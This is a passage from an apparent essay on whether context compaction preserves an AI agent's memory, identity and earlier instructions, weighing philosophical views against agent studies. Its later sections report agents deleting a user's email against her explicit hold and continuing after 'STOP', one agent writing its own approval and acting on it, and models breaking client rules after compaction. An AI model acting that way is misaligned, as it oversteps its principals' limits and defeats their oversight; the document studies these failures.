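The two thirds of open tasks that have no source in the table are not necessarily false memories, partly because of how a source is defined. The user's original request does not count as one because the agent can still see it after compaction, so an entry that repeats the request word for word has no source even though it is true. OpenClaw automatically places the current request first under "pending user requests" in each summary. With 667 summaries and 1,384 entries under that heading, this practice alone could account for nearly half of the entries.

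Min and Chen also found that, in their annotated sample, entries with a source were only slightly more likely to be correct than those without one (92.2% versus 90.6%).

Besides, a plan such as "Copy the invoices next" describes something that has not happened, so it cannot misrepresent an earlier event in the way that "verified copied files" can. It may be a bad plan, or one that the user never wanted, but these are faults in a decision and not in a memory.

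Whether a plan connects two stages depends on where it came from. If stage 2 of the migration decided to copy the invoices next, that intention connects it to stage 3. But suppose the compactor added the step while writing the summary. If the agent's own model writes the summary as the last act of a stage, as in *CompactionRL*, one could say that stage 2 formed the intention at the last moment. If a separate compactor adds the step, stage 3 is following another system's suggestion.

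The entry is a false memory only if it misstates the past. "Next: copy the invoices" would be harmless in all of these cases, but "we decided earlier to copy the invoices first" would be false in the last one. Min and Chen's figures cannot separate these cases, because the agent's own reasoning does not count as a source either. The 67.7% would include both a plan the agent had worked out at length and one the compactor had just made up.

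Such entries can still be unsafe to act on. In one case, a user asked the agent to reply to a friend with the movie titles the friend had requested. The summary shortened this to sending the movie list, and the agent sent every title in the user's notes. The shortened instruction changed the user's request, although it said nothing false about past events.

### When compaction costs little

Several experiments found that compaction did agents almost no harm. In an experiment separate from his forced-compaction test, Saha gave twelve agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 the same programming job, adding a missing option to a large open-source project. Every run went through at least one compaction and ended with code that passed the tests. Some of the agents had access to a memory store, but this made no difference to whether they succeeded.

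The agents did this partly by rereading. In nine of the runs, Saha counted 61 times when an agent reread something within the same session. In 24 of these cases (39%), a compaction came between the two readings. Most of the rereading occurred in three runs, and four runs had none, so an agent does not always need to go back. When it does, it learns the material a second time, as Kent does when Gray tells him about his own accident.

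Similarly, Salle and colleagues found that the timing of compaction made little difference to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on long tasks. GPT-5.4 showed no decline even in runs with sixteen or more compactions. The older GPT-5.3-Codex was more sensitive on PaperBench, where an agent has to reproduce a published paper's results. It scored 0.38 when it compacted most often and about 0.60 when it had more room. On ProgramBench, where an agent has to rebuild an existing program, frequent compaction did not clearly lower the score of any of the three models.

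The researchers also tried several alternatives to the usual method, in which the agent's own model writes the summary, but none did better. Some lowered one model's score but not another's. When Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the summaries, GPT-5.4's score on PaperBench fell from 0.59 to 0.43, while Claude Opus 4.6 showed no clear loss. GPT-5.4's score fell by the same amount when the harness removed the agent's earlier reasoning before summarizing, but neither of the other two models' scores did. A summary that is adequate for one model may therefore leave out something another needs, and counting the items it keeps cannot show this without also considering which model will read it.

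Salle and colleagues credit both the files, which the agents could reread, and the design of the benchmarks, in which the goal stays fixed and no user interrupts with new instructions. The coding results in *CompAct-Bench* also show that the files alone are often enough.

The evidence is fairly thin. Salle and colleagues used three research papers and two programs, and ran each configuration twice. Results on a third benchmark varied too much to support any conclusion. The scores also cover only runs that produced a valid submission, so they would not reflect any harm that stopped an agent from submitting one.

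### Losing one's place

Compaction can do harm even when an agent can look everything up again. In *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied agents in the same kind of simulated apps that Min and Chen used, where an agent can retrieve almost anything it has forgotten. If lost facts were the only problem, compaction should only lead to a few extra requests.

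Researchers took runs with at least one compaction, went back to the point where the agent had ended the task, and had the model choose its next action ten times from each of three versions of the history: the full history, a summary, and only the most recent messages, word for word. At the tightest context limit, about 2,000 tokens, the model ended the task in 66.6% of samples with the full history, 44.6% with a summary, and 77.2% with only the most recent messages. With a summary, the model more often carried on with work that was already complete.

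The summary may well have contained all the important facts, but Min and colleagues suggest that it lost the agent's place in the task. A sequence of actions and results shows what has just happened and what was about to follow, whereas a summary tends to reduce it to a list of accomplishments and plans. In a further test, they restored 590 compaction points and let the agent continue from each, with and without the latest summary. Right after compaction, agents more often attempted actions that the apps rejected, and a step later they began repeating earlier requests.

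The same study measured how much a summary changes what a model is likely to do next. On a scale where 0 means the same choices as with the full history and 1 means no overlap, the difference was 0.149 when the most recent history stayed in the context word for word, 0.233 when it was included only in the summary, and 0.289 when it was left out. By this measure, summarizing the recent history preserved about two fifths of the influence it had when kept word for word.

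This kind of measure fits the view that connection comes in degrees. It measures the past's effect on behavior, so it doesn't require deciding what counts as an item. However, the authors call the study preliminary, and the figure would surely vary with the model and the task. It also measures only how much of the past still has an effect, and can't establish whose past it is.

A few recent messages kept verbatim were also more useful than a summary of the whole history for judging whether the job was finished. This result favors the verbatim tail more than the argument about one-message tails might suggest.

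### Whether any of this is remembering

The experiments provide more evidence about accuracy than about the causal theory's other conditions for memory. If nine entries in ten are correct, as in Min and Chen's sample, a simulation theorist could argue that compaction is reliable enough for remembering. But the simulation theory doesn't specify how reliable is enough, and an overall accuracy rate provides little evidence about any one kind of entry.

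The experiments only partly test whether an entry was caused by the event it describes. Checking an entry against the tool outputs can expose an invention, since an event that never happened cannot have caused the entry. But an accurate report by a third party, such as Gray's story to Kent, would pass the same check.

The experiments measure how well an agent can take over work from a summary, not whether the past described in the summary is its own. In *CompAct-Bench*, the agent always continued from a summary written by a different model, and its score depended on whether it finished the task. A newly started agent given the same summary and files, and told that it was replacing a sick colleague, would have had much the same chance of finishing.

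Most of the tests also concern the wrong kind of content. They cover facts that the agent has read, such as build-freeze codes and drug strengths, and retaining those is semantic memory. None of these studies tests the agent on what it did. In a more direct experiment, an agent could delete one folder and watch its user delete another. Researchers could then compact the history and ask the agent which folder it had deleted. Frequent mistakes would show that summaries fail to preserve who acted, an error of the kind that memory normally rules out. If the agent answered correctly, the summaries must have preserved this, but researchers still couldn't tell whether it remembers deleting the folder or has only read that it did, because it would give the same answer in either case.

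## What else connects the stages: archives, workspaces, weights and character

Summaries and verbatim tails reach only the next stage, so anything they carry from stage 1 has to pass through every boundary before it reaches a later stage. Other things can connect distant stages directly. Many harnesses keep an archive of the full history, agents leave files behind, and every stage usually runs on the same model with the same fixed prompt. If any of these can serve as memory, a memory chain may survive a summary that drops everything.

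### Recovering a detail from an archive

Suppose the migration has nine stages and the agent can search an archive of its old messages. The summary at the start of stage 9 doesn't mention the backup folder. When the client asks for her backups, the agent searches for "backup" and finds two passages from stage 1: the listing of "old_bk" and the command that deleted it. The agent at stage 9 can now tell her that it deleted her backups and which files they were.

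If such a passage can count as memory, stage 9 has a direct link to stage 1. The data-processing inequality does not rule this out, because stage 9 can read stage 1's original history in the archive.

An archived passage also has a better claim to be memory than a summary does, at least on the strict view that nobody's judgment may come between an event and the memory of it, because the search selects passages without rewording them. However, a search tool usually returns the agent's old messages as a tool result, in the same form as a web page, whereas a verbatim tail presents them as the agent's own turns in the conversation. The agent then has to work out that it wrote the retrieved messages, and it may get this wrong if several agents write to one archive.

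### How much an archive helps

Colaco and Lahjouji compared an archive with repeated summaries in a small experiment. They ran Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model with 1.5 billion parameters, on a single consumer graphics card. The model read a long document in chunks. Twelve facts, each a key paired with a value, were spread through the text. In one version, the model's own summary replaced its working memory at every compaction. In the other, the system kept every chunk in an archive and retrieved the relevant one when asked a question. At the end, they asked the model for all twelve facts.

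With the archive, recall stayed near 0.95 however often compaction happened. With repeated summaries, recall ranged from 0.33 to 0.56 and was lowest when compaction was most frequent. Colaco and Lahjouji had predicted that errors would grow faster than linearly with the number of compactions. They report that summarizing lost roughly half the facts at every frequency, which does not clearly support that prediction.

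They present the numbers as illustrations, and a larger model would probably write better summaries. They also say the two methods had the same average budget. This can be true only of what the model reads at one time, since the archive holds the whole document. The comparison is fair for most agents, because they have much more disk space than room in the context window.

The test was also easy to search, because a question about a key-value fact normally contains the key, which gives the retrieval system an exact word to look for. Colaco and Lahjouji themselves warn that tests with this kind of overlap overstate a model's accuracy, which is far lower when the question and the passage share no words. The test also supplied the questions. Stage 9 searched for the backups because the client asked for them. If she had said nothing, it would have had no reason to look, and it could have finished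 the migration without learning that the agent had deleted anything.

Some questions about the past can't be answered from any single passage in the archive. Menon (2026), in *Persistent Identity in AI Agents*, separates focused questions, such as what the agent and user decided about a piece of software, from exhaustive ones, such as what patterns run through all their conversations. His system answers a focused question by retrieving the five most relevant entries, and an exhaustive one by summarizing the archive in pieces and combining the summaries. He estimates that about 90% of questions are focused. For the rest, the agent again receives a summary of summaries, although the archive still holds the original words.

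### Whether an unretrieved memory is a link

Even if stage 9 never runs the search, Locke's wording suggests that it could still have a link to stage 1, because he wrote that a person's identity reaches as far as consciousness "can be extended backwards" to past actions. A woman who could describe her breakfast if asked is connected to it even while she thinks about her work.

The structure of the chain gives another reason to count memories that an agent could retrieve. Suppose the summary at the fourth boundary loses everything, so that stages 1 to 4 form one chain and stages 5 to 9 form another. When stage 9 finds the deletion in the archive, its link to stage 1 joins the two chains. If we follow links in both directions, as a theory of identity must, we can now go from stage 5 forward to stage 9 and then back to stage 1, so stage 5 belongs to the same agent as stage 1.

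But stage 5 ended long before the search. If only actual retrieval counts, stages 1 and 5 belong to one agent only because the client asked her question at stage 9. It is strange that a later question should settle whether they do. If retrievable memories also count, stage 5 was linked to stage 1 from the start, because it could have run the same search.

"Can" needs limits, though. An agent can also find another agent's published log on the web, but finding it does not give the first agent a new past. Counting only retrievable records with the right cause would exclude that log, because it is another agent's record. It is less clear how hard a record can be to find and still count. A detail may be in an archive of a million messages but never turn up in any search the agent would think to try.

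It also matters who can retrieve the records. Software such as Inspect keeps the full message history whether or not the agent has a tool for reading it. Without the tool, stage 9 is like an amnesiac who could recover his memories only with a doctor's help. Locke's phrase does not settle whether such a man's consciousness "can" reach the lost years. If we count only what an agent can reach with its own tools, an operator can shorten the agent's past by switching off the search tool, without changing any records.

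Permanently erasing the archive is easier to judge. Locke imagined an objector who has lost the memory of part of his life "beyond a possibility of retrieving" it, and who asks whether he is still the one who did those things. Locke replied that he is the same man but not the same person. If an operator erases the archive, stage 9 is in this position with regard to the deletion, unless a summary or some other record mentions it. The chain reply softens this result, because stage 9 may still be connected to stage 1 through the stages between them, in which case erasing the archive removes only the direct connection.

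We often can't tell whether a person has lost a memory or just can't reach it, but someone can check whether an agent's file still exists. If a company erases its archives after thirty days, then on Locke's own theory the agent loses part of its past on a fixed schedule.

### When a record is part of the mind

The woman who reads about her first kiss in a diary learns about it without remembering it, and an agent that searches a log may be doing the same. But the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that some external records are part of a person's mind. In their example, Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address. Inga, whose memory is normal, recalls it. Clark and Chalmers held that both already believed the museum was at that address before Otto looked it up and Inga recalled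 it, because the notebook plays the same role for Otto that biological memory plays for Inga.

They did not want to count every book a person could open, so they named four features of Otto's notebook:

- It is available whenever the information is relevant, and he rarely acts without consulting it.
- He can get at the information easily.
- He trusts what he finds without checking.
- He consciously endorsed the information in the past, and it is in the notebook because he did.

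They were less sure that the last feature was necessary. Taken literally, it would require an agent to be conscious. A weaker substitute would require only that the agent accepted the information during its earlier work, for example by acting on it.

| Record | Available when relevant | Easy to reach | Trusted | Accepted earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note that the harness injects automatically | yes | yes, with no action needed | usually | only if the agent wrote it or acted on it |
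| Searchable log | only if the agent thinks of searching | partly, through one or more tool calls | partly | partly, since it records everything |
| Code repository | yes, for work on that code | yes, by opening files | partly, since agents often test code first | yes, for the agent's own changes |

The injected note meets the first three conditions best. It is more dependable than Otto's notebook, which he can leave at home. But a fixed prompt or a briefing written by a stranger meets them equally well. The ten facts that Saha's harness restored after each compaction would have been just as available and trusted in the context of an agent that had never read the original file. The last condition therefore matters most for a theory of identity, because only it ties the record to the agent's own past.

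Only some of the log meets that condition. It contains the agent's own commands, but also error messages it ignored and plans it dropped a minute later, all of which the software saved without anyone's endorsement. An agent that believes whatever it retrieves is also easy to deceive because, as Colaco and Lahjouji point out, an archive can preserve text planted by an attacker. A careful agent would check important entries, but the more it checks, the less the log resembles Otto's notebook.

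The repository is available and easy to read, and *CompAct-Bench* found that it often lets an agent finish a job without a summary. It mostly contains the results of the work. A bricklayer who finds a half-built wall can see where to lay the next brick without remembering that he laid the others. A version history, which lists each change with its date and author, is closer to a record of events, but several agents may save their changes under one account name, so it may not show which agent did what.

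Otto's case is also about belief. A notebook entry can give him the belief that the museum is at a certain address, which is semantic memory. If the notebook records that he visited the museum in May, the same argument gives him a belief about the visit, not a memory of it. Clark and Chalmers's conditions could therefore make an archive part of the agent's mind without making it episodic memory. The archive would still connect two stages in Parfit's sense, since he counts shared beliefs as connections.

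### Weights, prompt and character

The model's weights, the fixed prompt and the character they produce also last from stage to stage, and none of them depends on memory. Someone who thinks a person survives as long as their brain does might treat the weights as the agent's brain.

However, one set of weights serves many sessions at once. While the agent deletes one client's backups, the same model may be warning a different client in another session never to delete hers. If sharing weights were enough to make the sessions one agent, a single agent would be doing both. The same objection applies to sharing a fixed prompt.

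The objection does not apply to a weaker claim, that a later stage must have the same weights as an earlier one *and* be linked to it by memory. Memory then identifies the agent's own past, and the weights only rule out some candidates. Weights could also become distinctive if someone trained a model on one agent's transcripts and used the result for that agent alone. They would then carry traces of that agent's past and no other agent's.

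Compaction doesn't change the weights or the prompt. If identity depends only on these, the agent survives compaction, but it would also survive having its entire history erased and being given to a new client. This makes the view hard to accept as an account of what makes the migrating agent the one it is.

Character seems more promising, because it can belong to one agent in particular. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) quotes Chalmers on the hundreds of emails he has received from people who think that a new AI entity, with its own name, beliefs and projects, has gradually emerged from their conversations. Congdon regards such "awakenings" as an illusion at best. But a long conversation can shape a model's manner, and that acquired manner, unlike the model's usual helpfulness, is distinctive.

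An agent's acquired manner is also what compaction is most likely to remove. It is in the history, and a compactor told to record the current state and next steps is unlikely to describe it. The agent's usual character returns at every stage because it comes from the weights and the prompt. The character that survives compaction best is therefore mostly what the agent shares with other agents.

Character can also change while the history stays complete. Congdon describes a user who tells a chatbot to act as a Python interpreter and output only code. Every earlier message is still in the context, but hardly any of the earlier personality remains. He asks whether this is a different interlocutor or the same one behaving oddly. A memory theorist can say it is the same one, just as a man in a foul mood is the same man because he still remembers his morning. The question is harder for someone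 who bases identity on character.

### Resting identity on several supports

Menon thinks human identity has several anchors rather than one, including episodic memory, learned skills, emotional attachments, bodily habits and the way other people treat someone, so it can survive the loss of one. His main example is Jimmie G., a patient described by the neurologist Oliver Sacks. Jimmie had severe Korsakoff's syndrome, could not form new memories, and believed it was still 1945. Yet he responded to music, took part in religious services with full attention, and could do complicated things he had learned earlier.

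He defines an agent's *anchor resilience* as *k* if its identity can survive the complete loss of up to *k* − 1 anchors. He says most current agents have a resilience of 1, because losing the memory store destroys everything. His own program, soul.py, has a resilience of 2 because it describes the agent's personality and values in one file and keeps past exchanges in another. He proposes adding files for procedures, for what matters to the agent and for its relationships. He claims only that agents can have functional identity, meaning consistent behavior, values and knowledge, not that they are conscious.

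His formal test compares behavior. The behavioral signature of agent *A* at time *t*, written B(*A*, *t*), is the probability of each response it might give to each input. Two states of an agent have identity continuity if

D(B(*A*, *t*) ‖ B(*A*, *t*′)) < ε

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and ε is a chosen threshold.

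This relation has Reid's problem. Suppose the probability that an agent asks permission before deleting a file is 50% in stage 1, 60% in stage 2 and 70% in stage 3. For this choice alone, the divergence is about 0.020 between stages 1 and 2, 0.023 between stages 2 and 3, and 0.087 between stages 1 and 3. With ε set at 0.05, stage 1 is continuous with stage 2 and stage 2 with stage 3, but stage 1 is not continuous with stage 3. Identity has to be transitive, so Menon would need to define it by a chain of stages, each continuous with the next.

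The test also fails to distinguish copies. Two agents that start with the same model and the same personality file have the same signature, so they count as one until their histories make them behave differently. This problem is easy to miss in Jimmie's case, because his skills and attachments were his by virtue of there being only one Jimmie, with one body and one life. Menon notes that Jimmie, unlike an agent, was a continuous subject of experience, but the fact that nobody could copy him matters just as much for identifying which past was his. If compaction destroys the memory file and leaves the personality file, a well-defined character survives without a particular past.

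The case for several supports is stronger if they have different functions. Memory or an archive could determine which past belongs to an agent, while weights and character determine how much the later stage resembles the earlier one. In that case, Menon's supports cannot substitute for one another, because even a close resemblance would not determine which past belongs to the agent.

### Recalling facts separately and using them together

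An agent that can retrieve every fact about itself may still never have the relevant ones together when it acts. Perrier and Bennett (2026) make this precise in *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*. They divide an agent's identity into ingredients, such as its name, role and goals, and distinguish those that are only in a memory store from active ones, which are present in a way that can affect the model's next output.

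They then look at a window of several steps, where a step might be a model call or a search. Let ◇*p* mean that ingredient *p* is active at one or more steps in the window. Then

◇(*p* ∧ *q*) implies ◇*p* ∧ ◇*q*, but ◇*p* ∧ ◇*q* does not imply ◇(*p* ∧ *q*).

Two ingredients can each be active at some step without ever being active together, for example if *p* is active only at step 1 and *q* only at step 2. Perrier and Bennett turn this difference into two scores. The weak score is the share of windows in which every ingredient is active at some point, and the strong score is the share in which all of them are active at once. The strong score can never be higher than the weak one, because ingredients that are active together are each active at some point.

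The same gap affects memories of the past. In stage 9, let *p* be "the agent deleted old_bk" and *q* be "old_bk held the client's backups". Suppose the agent retrieves *p*, the harness clears that result to save room, and the agent then retrieves *q*. If asked about either fact alone, the agent could search and answer correctly. But no model call has both facts in its context, so the agent may never conclude that it deleted the client's backups. For this window, the weak score is 1 and the strong score is 0.

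This logical result shows that the failure is possible, but not how often it happens. In most harnesses a retrieved passage stays in the context for a while, and two short facts normally fit. The risk is greater when a decision depends on many facts or when retrieval brings up competing facts, which Perrier and Bennett think can break up an agent's identity.

Compaction can help here, because a summary that includes "deleted old_bk, which held the client's backups" puts both facts into every call of the next stage. An archive makes far more facts available but leaves the agent to put them together. This is a reason to use both. It also complicates the idea that any retrievable memory is a link in the chain. The officer in Reid's story can recall the flogging together with whatever else he knows about it, but an agent might be able to retrieve each part of an event without ever remembering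 the event as a whole.

Perrier and Bennett set out two rival hypotheses about whether a conscious moment would need its ingredients to be active at the same time. One requires this, and the other allows the ingredients to be spread across the window. Anyone can calculate Perrier and Bennett's scores without choosing between the hypotheses.

### Chalmers's threads

Memory is central to Chalmers's account in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. He argues that a user in a conversation with a model is talking to a virtual entity bound to a thread of memory.

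He reaches this conclusion by elimination, as Congdon recounts. The interlocutor cannot be the model itself, because the weights are only numbers until something runs them. It cannot be one piece of hardware either, because each machine serves many users and a conversation may move between machines. A virtual copy of the model, spread over several machines, is a better candidate. But a service can switch models in the middle of a conversation, and this does not seem to destroy the interlocutor.

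The remaining connection between stages is the conversation passed from one to the next. Chalmers calls one running instance of a model the *successor* of another if it receives the other's conversational history, including the latest input and output, as its context. A *thread* is a series of instances, each the successor of the one before. Strictly, each member is an instance during a single step, because one instance handles many conversations. Chalmers describes the successor relation as roughly a memory relation, so a thread closely resembles Grice's series of total temporary states.

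He also doesn't assume that the interlocutor has a mind. He says a system has a *quasi-belief* if its behavior makes sense on the assumption that it has the corresponding belief. By this standard, a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has quasi-beliefs about the apartment. A thread can therefore be one quasi-agent without being conscious. To claim that it is also one conscious AI over time, one would have to assume that some of its members are conscious.

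Congdon objects that "the model" is too fluid for this. Some services route each message to whichever of several models suits it, and many models use different parts of their weights for different tokens. Two models could even write alternate words and probably still produce a coherent reply. He concludes that threads, if they exist, exist only at the level of single tokens. He treats a change of model as the start of a new thread, but the definition he quotes mentions only the history that passes from one instance to the next, so by that definition a thread continues when a message is routed to a different model.

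Compaction is a more serious difficulty. The calls within a stage form a thread, which includes the call that writes the summary if the agent's own model writes it. The next call receives only the fixed prompt, the summary and perhaps a short tail. Taken literally, the definition therefore ends the thread right after the summary, and an agent that is compacted twenty times is twenty-one interlocutors.

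Chalmers could relax the definition, since he says only that the relation is *roughly* memory. If a successor needs only some of the earlier history, the thread continues across the compaction boundary. But he would then have to say whether a compactor's summary counts as history, and how much history is enough, since without a minimum, keeping only the last message would continue any thread. A defender of threads could also point to the archive, from which the whole history could in principle be restored. But one archive can be loaded into two sessions at once, and then the thread branches and cannot be a single interlocutor in both.

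### Birch's objection

The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks there is no persisting interlocutor even before compaction. In *AI Consciousness*, a 2025 manuscript, he argues that each step of a conversation is a separate processing event. One reply may come from a data center in Vancouver and the next from one in Virginia. The companion or assistant the user seems to be talking to is a character, and Birch thinks nothing that persists from step to step could be this character.

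Running on several machines does not by itself prevent the interlocutor from being a single thing. Chalmers compares it to an online shopping cart, which also runs on many machines but is still one cart. Birch's argument depends more on his answer to the psychological theory. He compares the model to a medical practice where patients see a different doctor every time. If the doctors started writing full transcripts for their successors to read, nobody would accept their claim that the patient now has the same doctor at every visit. Birch adds that the model's internal state at one step does little to determine its state at the next, so there is too little continuity for identity on any reasonable theory.

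This objection has a good reply, at least within a stage. Successive doctors have different brains, and a transcript of a consultation captures little of what the previous doctor saw and thought. But two model calls have the same weights, and the transcript is nearly everything the earlier call had to work with. As long as the transcript is unchanged, the later call can rebuild the earlier call's state from it. The earlier state mainly leaves open which words come next, because the software usually picks them partly at random. That randomness doesn't break the continuity between calls, just as a person doesn't become someone else by tossing a coin to choose between two restaurants.

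This reply depends on the transcript, which compaction removes. The next call has the same weights but only a short account of what happened, like a new doctor who has the same training as the last one but only a referral letter. Birch's comparison therefore fits the boundary between two stages much better than it fits two replies within one stage. An archive helps because the new doctor can request the full notes, but she has to know which notes to request, and the letter may give her no reason to request any.

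## Whether earlier instructions still bind after compaction

A summary can accurately describe the work done and still omit a promise, just as a referral letter can describe a patient's treatment but omit that her last doctor promised to call her before changing it. Suppose that during stage 1 of a migration the client writes, "From now on, ask me before you delete anything," and the agent agrees. The next summary correctly lists the deleted folder, the space freed and the tables copied, but leaves out her request. When the disk fills up again in stage 2, the agent deletes a folder of old logs without asking.

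### Intentions as links

Besides memories, Parfit's direct connections include intentions that people later carry out. When stage 1 agreed to ask first, it formed something like an intention, at least in the limited sense that agreeing would affect what it did next. If a line in the summary had led stage 2 to ask about the logs, that would have connected the two stages. The example lacks this connection, although every fact in the summary is correct.

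An intention to hold back is harder to trace than an intention to copy the invoices. A cautious model might ask before deleting anything, whatever its user had said. Stage 2's behavior would then match stage 1's intention only by coincidence, as a lucky guess can match a past event without being a memory of it. To establish a link between the stages, we need to know whether the agent would have acted differently without the instruction.

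Having a record of a commitment is also different from being committed. A man can remember promising to stop smoking while he lights a cigarette, and a stage can read "the client wants us to ask before deleting" and delete the logs anyway.

The client's request is a constraint, an instruction that limits how the agent may act. A compactor that focuses on what the agent needs to continue can easily leave constraints out, because the agent can continue without them.

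### Summer Yue's inbox

The best-known case involves Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta's superintelligence lab. In February 2026 she asked an agent running on OpenClaw, the system whose summaries Min and Chen examined, to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to." The agent began deleting her mail. Willison (2026), who reproduces her posts on his weblog, describes screenshots in which she writes "Do not do that" and then "STOP OPENCLAW" while the agent keeps issuing commands. She had to run to her computer to shut the agent down.

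Yue said the same request had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and she said the compaction lost her instruction. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* adds that she had given the instruction in the chat and not in MEMORY.md, a file whose contents survive compaction.

Yue's explanation is plausible, but nobody appears to have confirmed it independently. She had some doubts herself, saying in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* that she had earlier deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find, but may have missed something. Losing the original instruction also doesn't explain why the agent carried on after she told it to stop, unless those messages failed to reach the model in time.

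Afterwards Yue asked the agent whether it remembered being told not to act until she approved. According to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." It said it had now written the rule into MEMORY.md and that the violation wouldn't happen again.

The reply is weak evidence of memory, because Yue's question had just restated the rule. The agent could have got the rule from her question, as Kent got his account of the accident from Gray. It could also have found her original message in a stored log. Or the rule may have been in its context all along, in which case compaction was not to blame.

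### The inbox experiment

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the situation with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, and OpenClaw's compaction prompt. They gave the agent tools for reading and deleting emails, and 460 emails that together exceeded the 100,000 tokens it could use before compaction. The user asked it to suggest deletions but not to delete anything until told to. The researchers ran the task 20 times up to the first compaction, then continued each run five times with a message such as "Keep going". None of these messages authorized a deletion.

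The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted mail in 30 of the 100 continuations. The researchers report the result before compaction as 0 of 100, but the continuations share the same 20 beginnings, so only 20 separate runs support it.

OpenClaw's prompt has a section for constraints and preferences, but only 5 of the 20 summaries kept the rule. One of the others changed the task to deleting promotional and spam emails. The agent deleted mail in 28 of the sessions that started from a summary without the rule (37%) and in 2 of those that started from a summary with it (8%).

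Wang and colleagues then repeated the continuations from the same summaries but restated the rule in the first message. The agent still deleted mail in 13 of 100 sessions. In one, it wrote its own statement of approval and acted on it. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the deletion tool at the same time. Forgetting did not cause these failures, though a summary that described the job as deleting mail may have contributed.

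### How much influence a rule keeps

A second test by Wang and colleagues comes close to measuring a link of intention, because it compares what an agent does with and without a rule. They placed rules such as "draft emails but let me send them" at the start of long agent histories, then gave the agent a request to which the rule applied, such as emailing a colleague, and let it respond freely.

| What the agent received | Responses that followed the rule |
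|---|---|
| Full history, no rule | 27.8% |
| Full history with the rule | 73.4% |
| Summary of the history with the rule | 31.8% |
| Summary, with the rule added after it | 99.7% |

The researchers express the influence that survives compaction as a fraction, which they call effective retention:

ER = (*c*ₛ − *c*₀) / (*c*ᵣ − *c*₀)

Here *c*ₛ is the rate of compliance with the rule when the summary is present, *c*₀ the rate with no rule, and *c*ᵣ the rate when the rule is added after the summary. An ER of 1 means the rule affects behavior as much as if someone had just restated it, and an ER of 0 means it has no effect. In this test ER is about 6%, and it stays below 9% regardless of how one counts the responses a judge found unclear.

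On average, then, the later stage behaved almost as if it had never been given the rule. More than a quarter of responses followed the rule even when nobody had given it, so a single response that follows it is weak evidence of a link between the earlier and later stages. Text can also lose influence without compaction. When the full history was still in context, the agent ignored the rule about a quarter of the time.

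### Taking a rule out and putting it back

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested seven models on nine tasks. Each task set a rule, such as not emailing anyone outside the company, and later asked for something the rule forbade. No model broke the rule while it was in context. After a single compaction, the models broke it in 30% of episodes. The rate ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5.

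The increase was 50 percentage points for company policies, such as a $100 spending limit, and 6 points for acts that models tend to refuse anyway, such as disclosing a customer's social security number. Training makes up for the loss of a rule that most users would want, but whether a model follows a client's own rule depends almost entirely on whether the summary includes it.

To check that the missing rule was the cause, Chen edited the summaries given to GLM-5.1. The model broke the rule in 60% of episodes when the summary omitted it and in 0% when Chen restored it. The model also obeyed the rule throughout an uncompacted history of 5,900 tokens, so a history of that length was not enough to cause the failure.

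Chen then had three models continue from one another's summaries, using only the company policies. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 7% of episodes with its own summaries but in 53% with DeepSeek's. DeepSeek broke it in 93% of episodes with its own summaries and 13% with GLM's. Each pairing had only 15 episodes, but the differences are large. When an agent appears to follow earlier instructions after compaction, the reason may be the model that wrote the summary.

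As Chen reduced the summary length limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%. Repeated compaction also increased violations, which reached 78% after four rounds.

### Why the rates differ

Compactors kept 17% of constraints on average in the broader tests by Wang and colleagues, compared with 81% of users' instructions in the coding sessions Salle and colleagues examined.

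Part of the gap arises because the studies counted different things. More than a third of the instructions in the coding sessions were about what to build, and a compactor that records the task will usually include those. Wang and colleagues excluded the task itself from their definition of a constraint. In the coding sessions, about 64% of the instructions that limited method or scope survived.

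The histories differed as well. Wang and colleagues usually planted one rule in the first message of a history of about 100,000 tokens. One set of histories joined an average of 128 separate chats, so little in them indicated that a rule from the first chat still applied. People in a real coding session mostly work on one project, and Salle and colleagues counted only instructions still in force. In the planted-rule tests, moving the rule from the first message to the last raised retention from 36% to 80% with one compactor.

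Wang and colleagues also tested 126 constraints that people had written into software issues, and no compactor kept more than 28.6% of them, so artificial placement can't be the whole explanation. The choice of compactor also matters. GPT-5.4-mini, using OpenClaw's prompt, kept 98% of the rules planted in research tasks and 6.7% of those planted in chats. The judging model in the planted tests looked for stated instructions, while the one for the coding sessions also accepted rules that the summary clearly implied.

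How often agents break rules varies even more. For Chen's study, the table uses 81 compacted episodes in which three models voted on whether the rule had survived. The last two rows come from Salle and colleagues, who looked at what the agents did after each summary.

| Setting | Broken when the summary kept the rule | Broken when the summary dropped it |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated inbox (Wang and colleagues) | 8% of 25 | 37% of 75 |
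| Requests for a forbidden act (Chen) | 0% of 18 | 40% of 63 |
| Rebuilding a program | 0.3% of 1,040 | 0.6% of 3,940 |
| Real coding sessions | 19% of 137 | 29% of 24 |

The experiments by Chen and by Wang and colleagues made violations likely. Chen directly asked the agent to do what the rule forbade, and Wang and colleagues' inbox task led toward deletion. After a compaction, the agents rebuilding a program broke only the rule against going online, and nobody had asked them to go online. In the coding sessions, half of the dropped constraints never became relevant again. The differences in the last two rows could easily be due to chance, and Salle and colleagues do not claim that dropping a rule caused more violations. Claude Opus 4.6 broke a rule in twelve runs while rebuilding a program, and in ten of them it did so before any compaction.

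Losing a rule is therefore dangerous mainly when the next stage has a reason to do what the rule forbids. For example, an agent with a full disk and a migration to finish has such a reason.

### A forgotten promise and a missed order

Stage 2 deleted the client's logs without asking. It is not obvious whether it broke her instruction or simply never received it.

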